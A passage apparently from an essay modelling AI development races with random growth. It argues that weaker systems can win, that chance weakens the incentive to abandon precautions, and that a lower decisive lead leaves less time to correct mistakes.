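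### If the most capable system doesn't win

In the race model, the most capable team always wins, so making that team safe would be enough to prevent a disaster. With noisy growth, a weaker system can win. If a 1.5-fold lead decides the contest, the weaker of two systems has a 29% chance of winning, and safety work on the favourite alone leaves that much of the risk untouched. With nine rivals instead of one, the favourite could easily be less likely to win than the others combined, so every system with a realistic chance of winning needs to be safe.

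Chance also weakens the temptation to abandon precautions. Suppose precautions lower a developer's annual growth by 10 points, so that its system is the weaker of two. The developer still wins 29% of the time if a 1.5-fold lead is decisive, but only 8% if the lead has to be threefold. Abandoning the precautions would raise its chance to 50% in either case, a gain of 21 percentage points with the lower threshold, where luck matters more, and 42 with the higher one.

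However, a low bar leaves less time to correct a mistake. The 1.5-fold contest lasts 1.7 years on average, compared with 9.2 years for the threefold one. Since the early leader is often the weaker system, people who wait to see which AI is pulling ahead before they examine it closely may have very little time left to correct a mistake.
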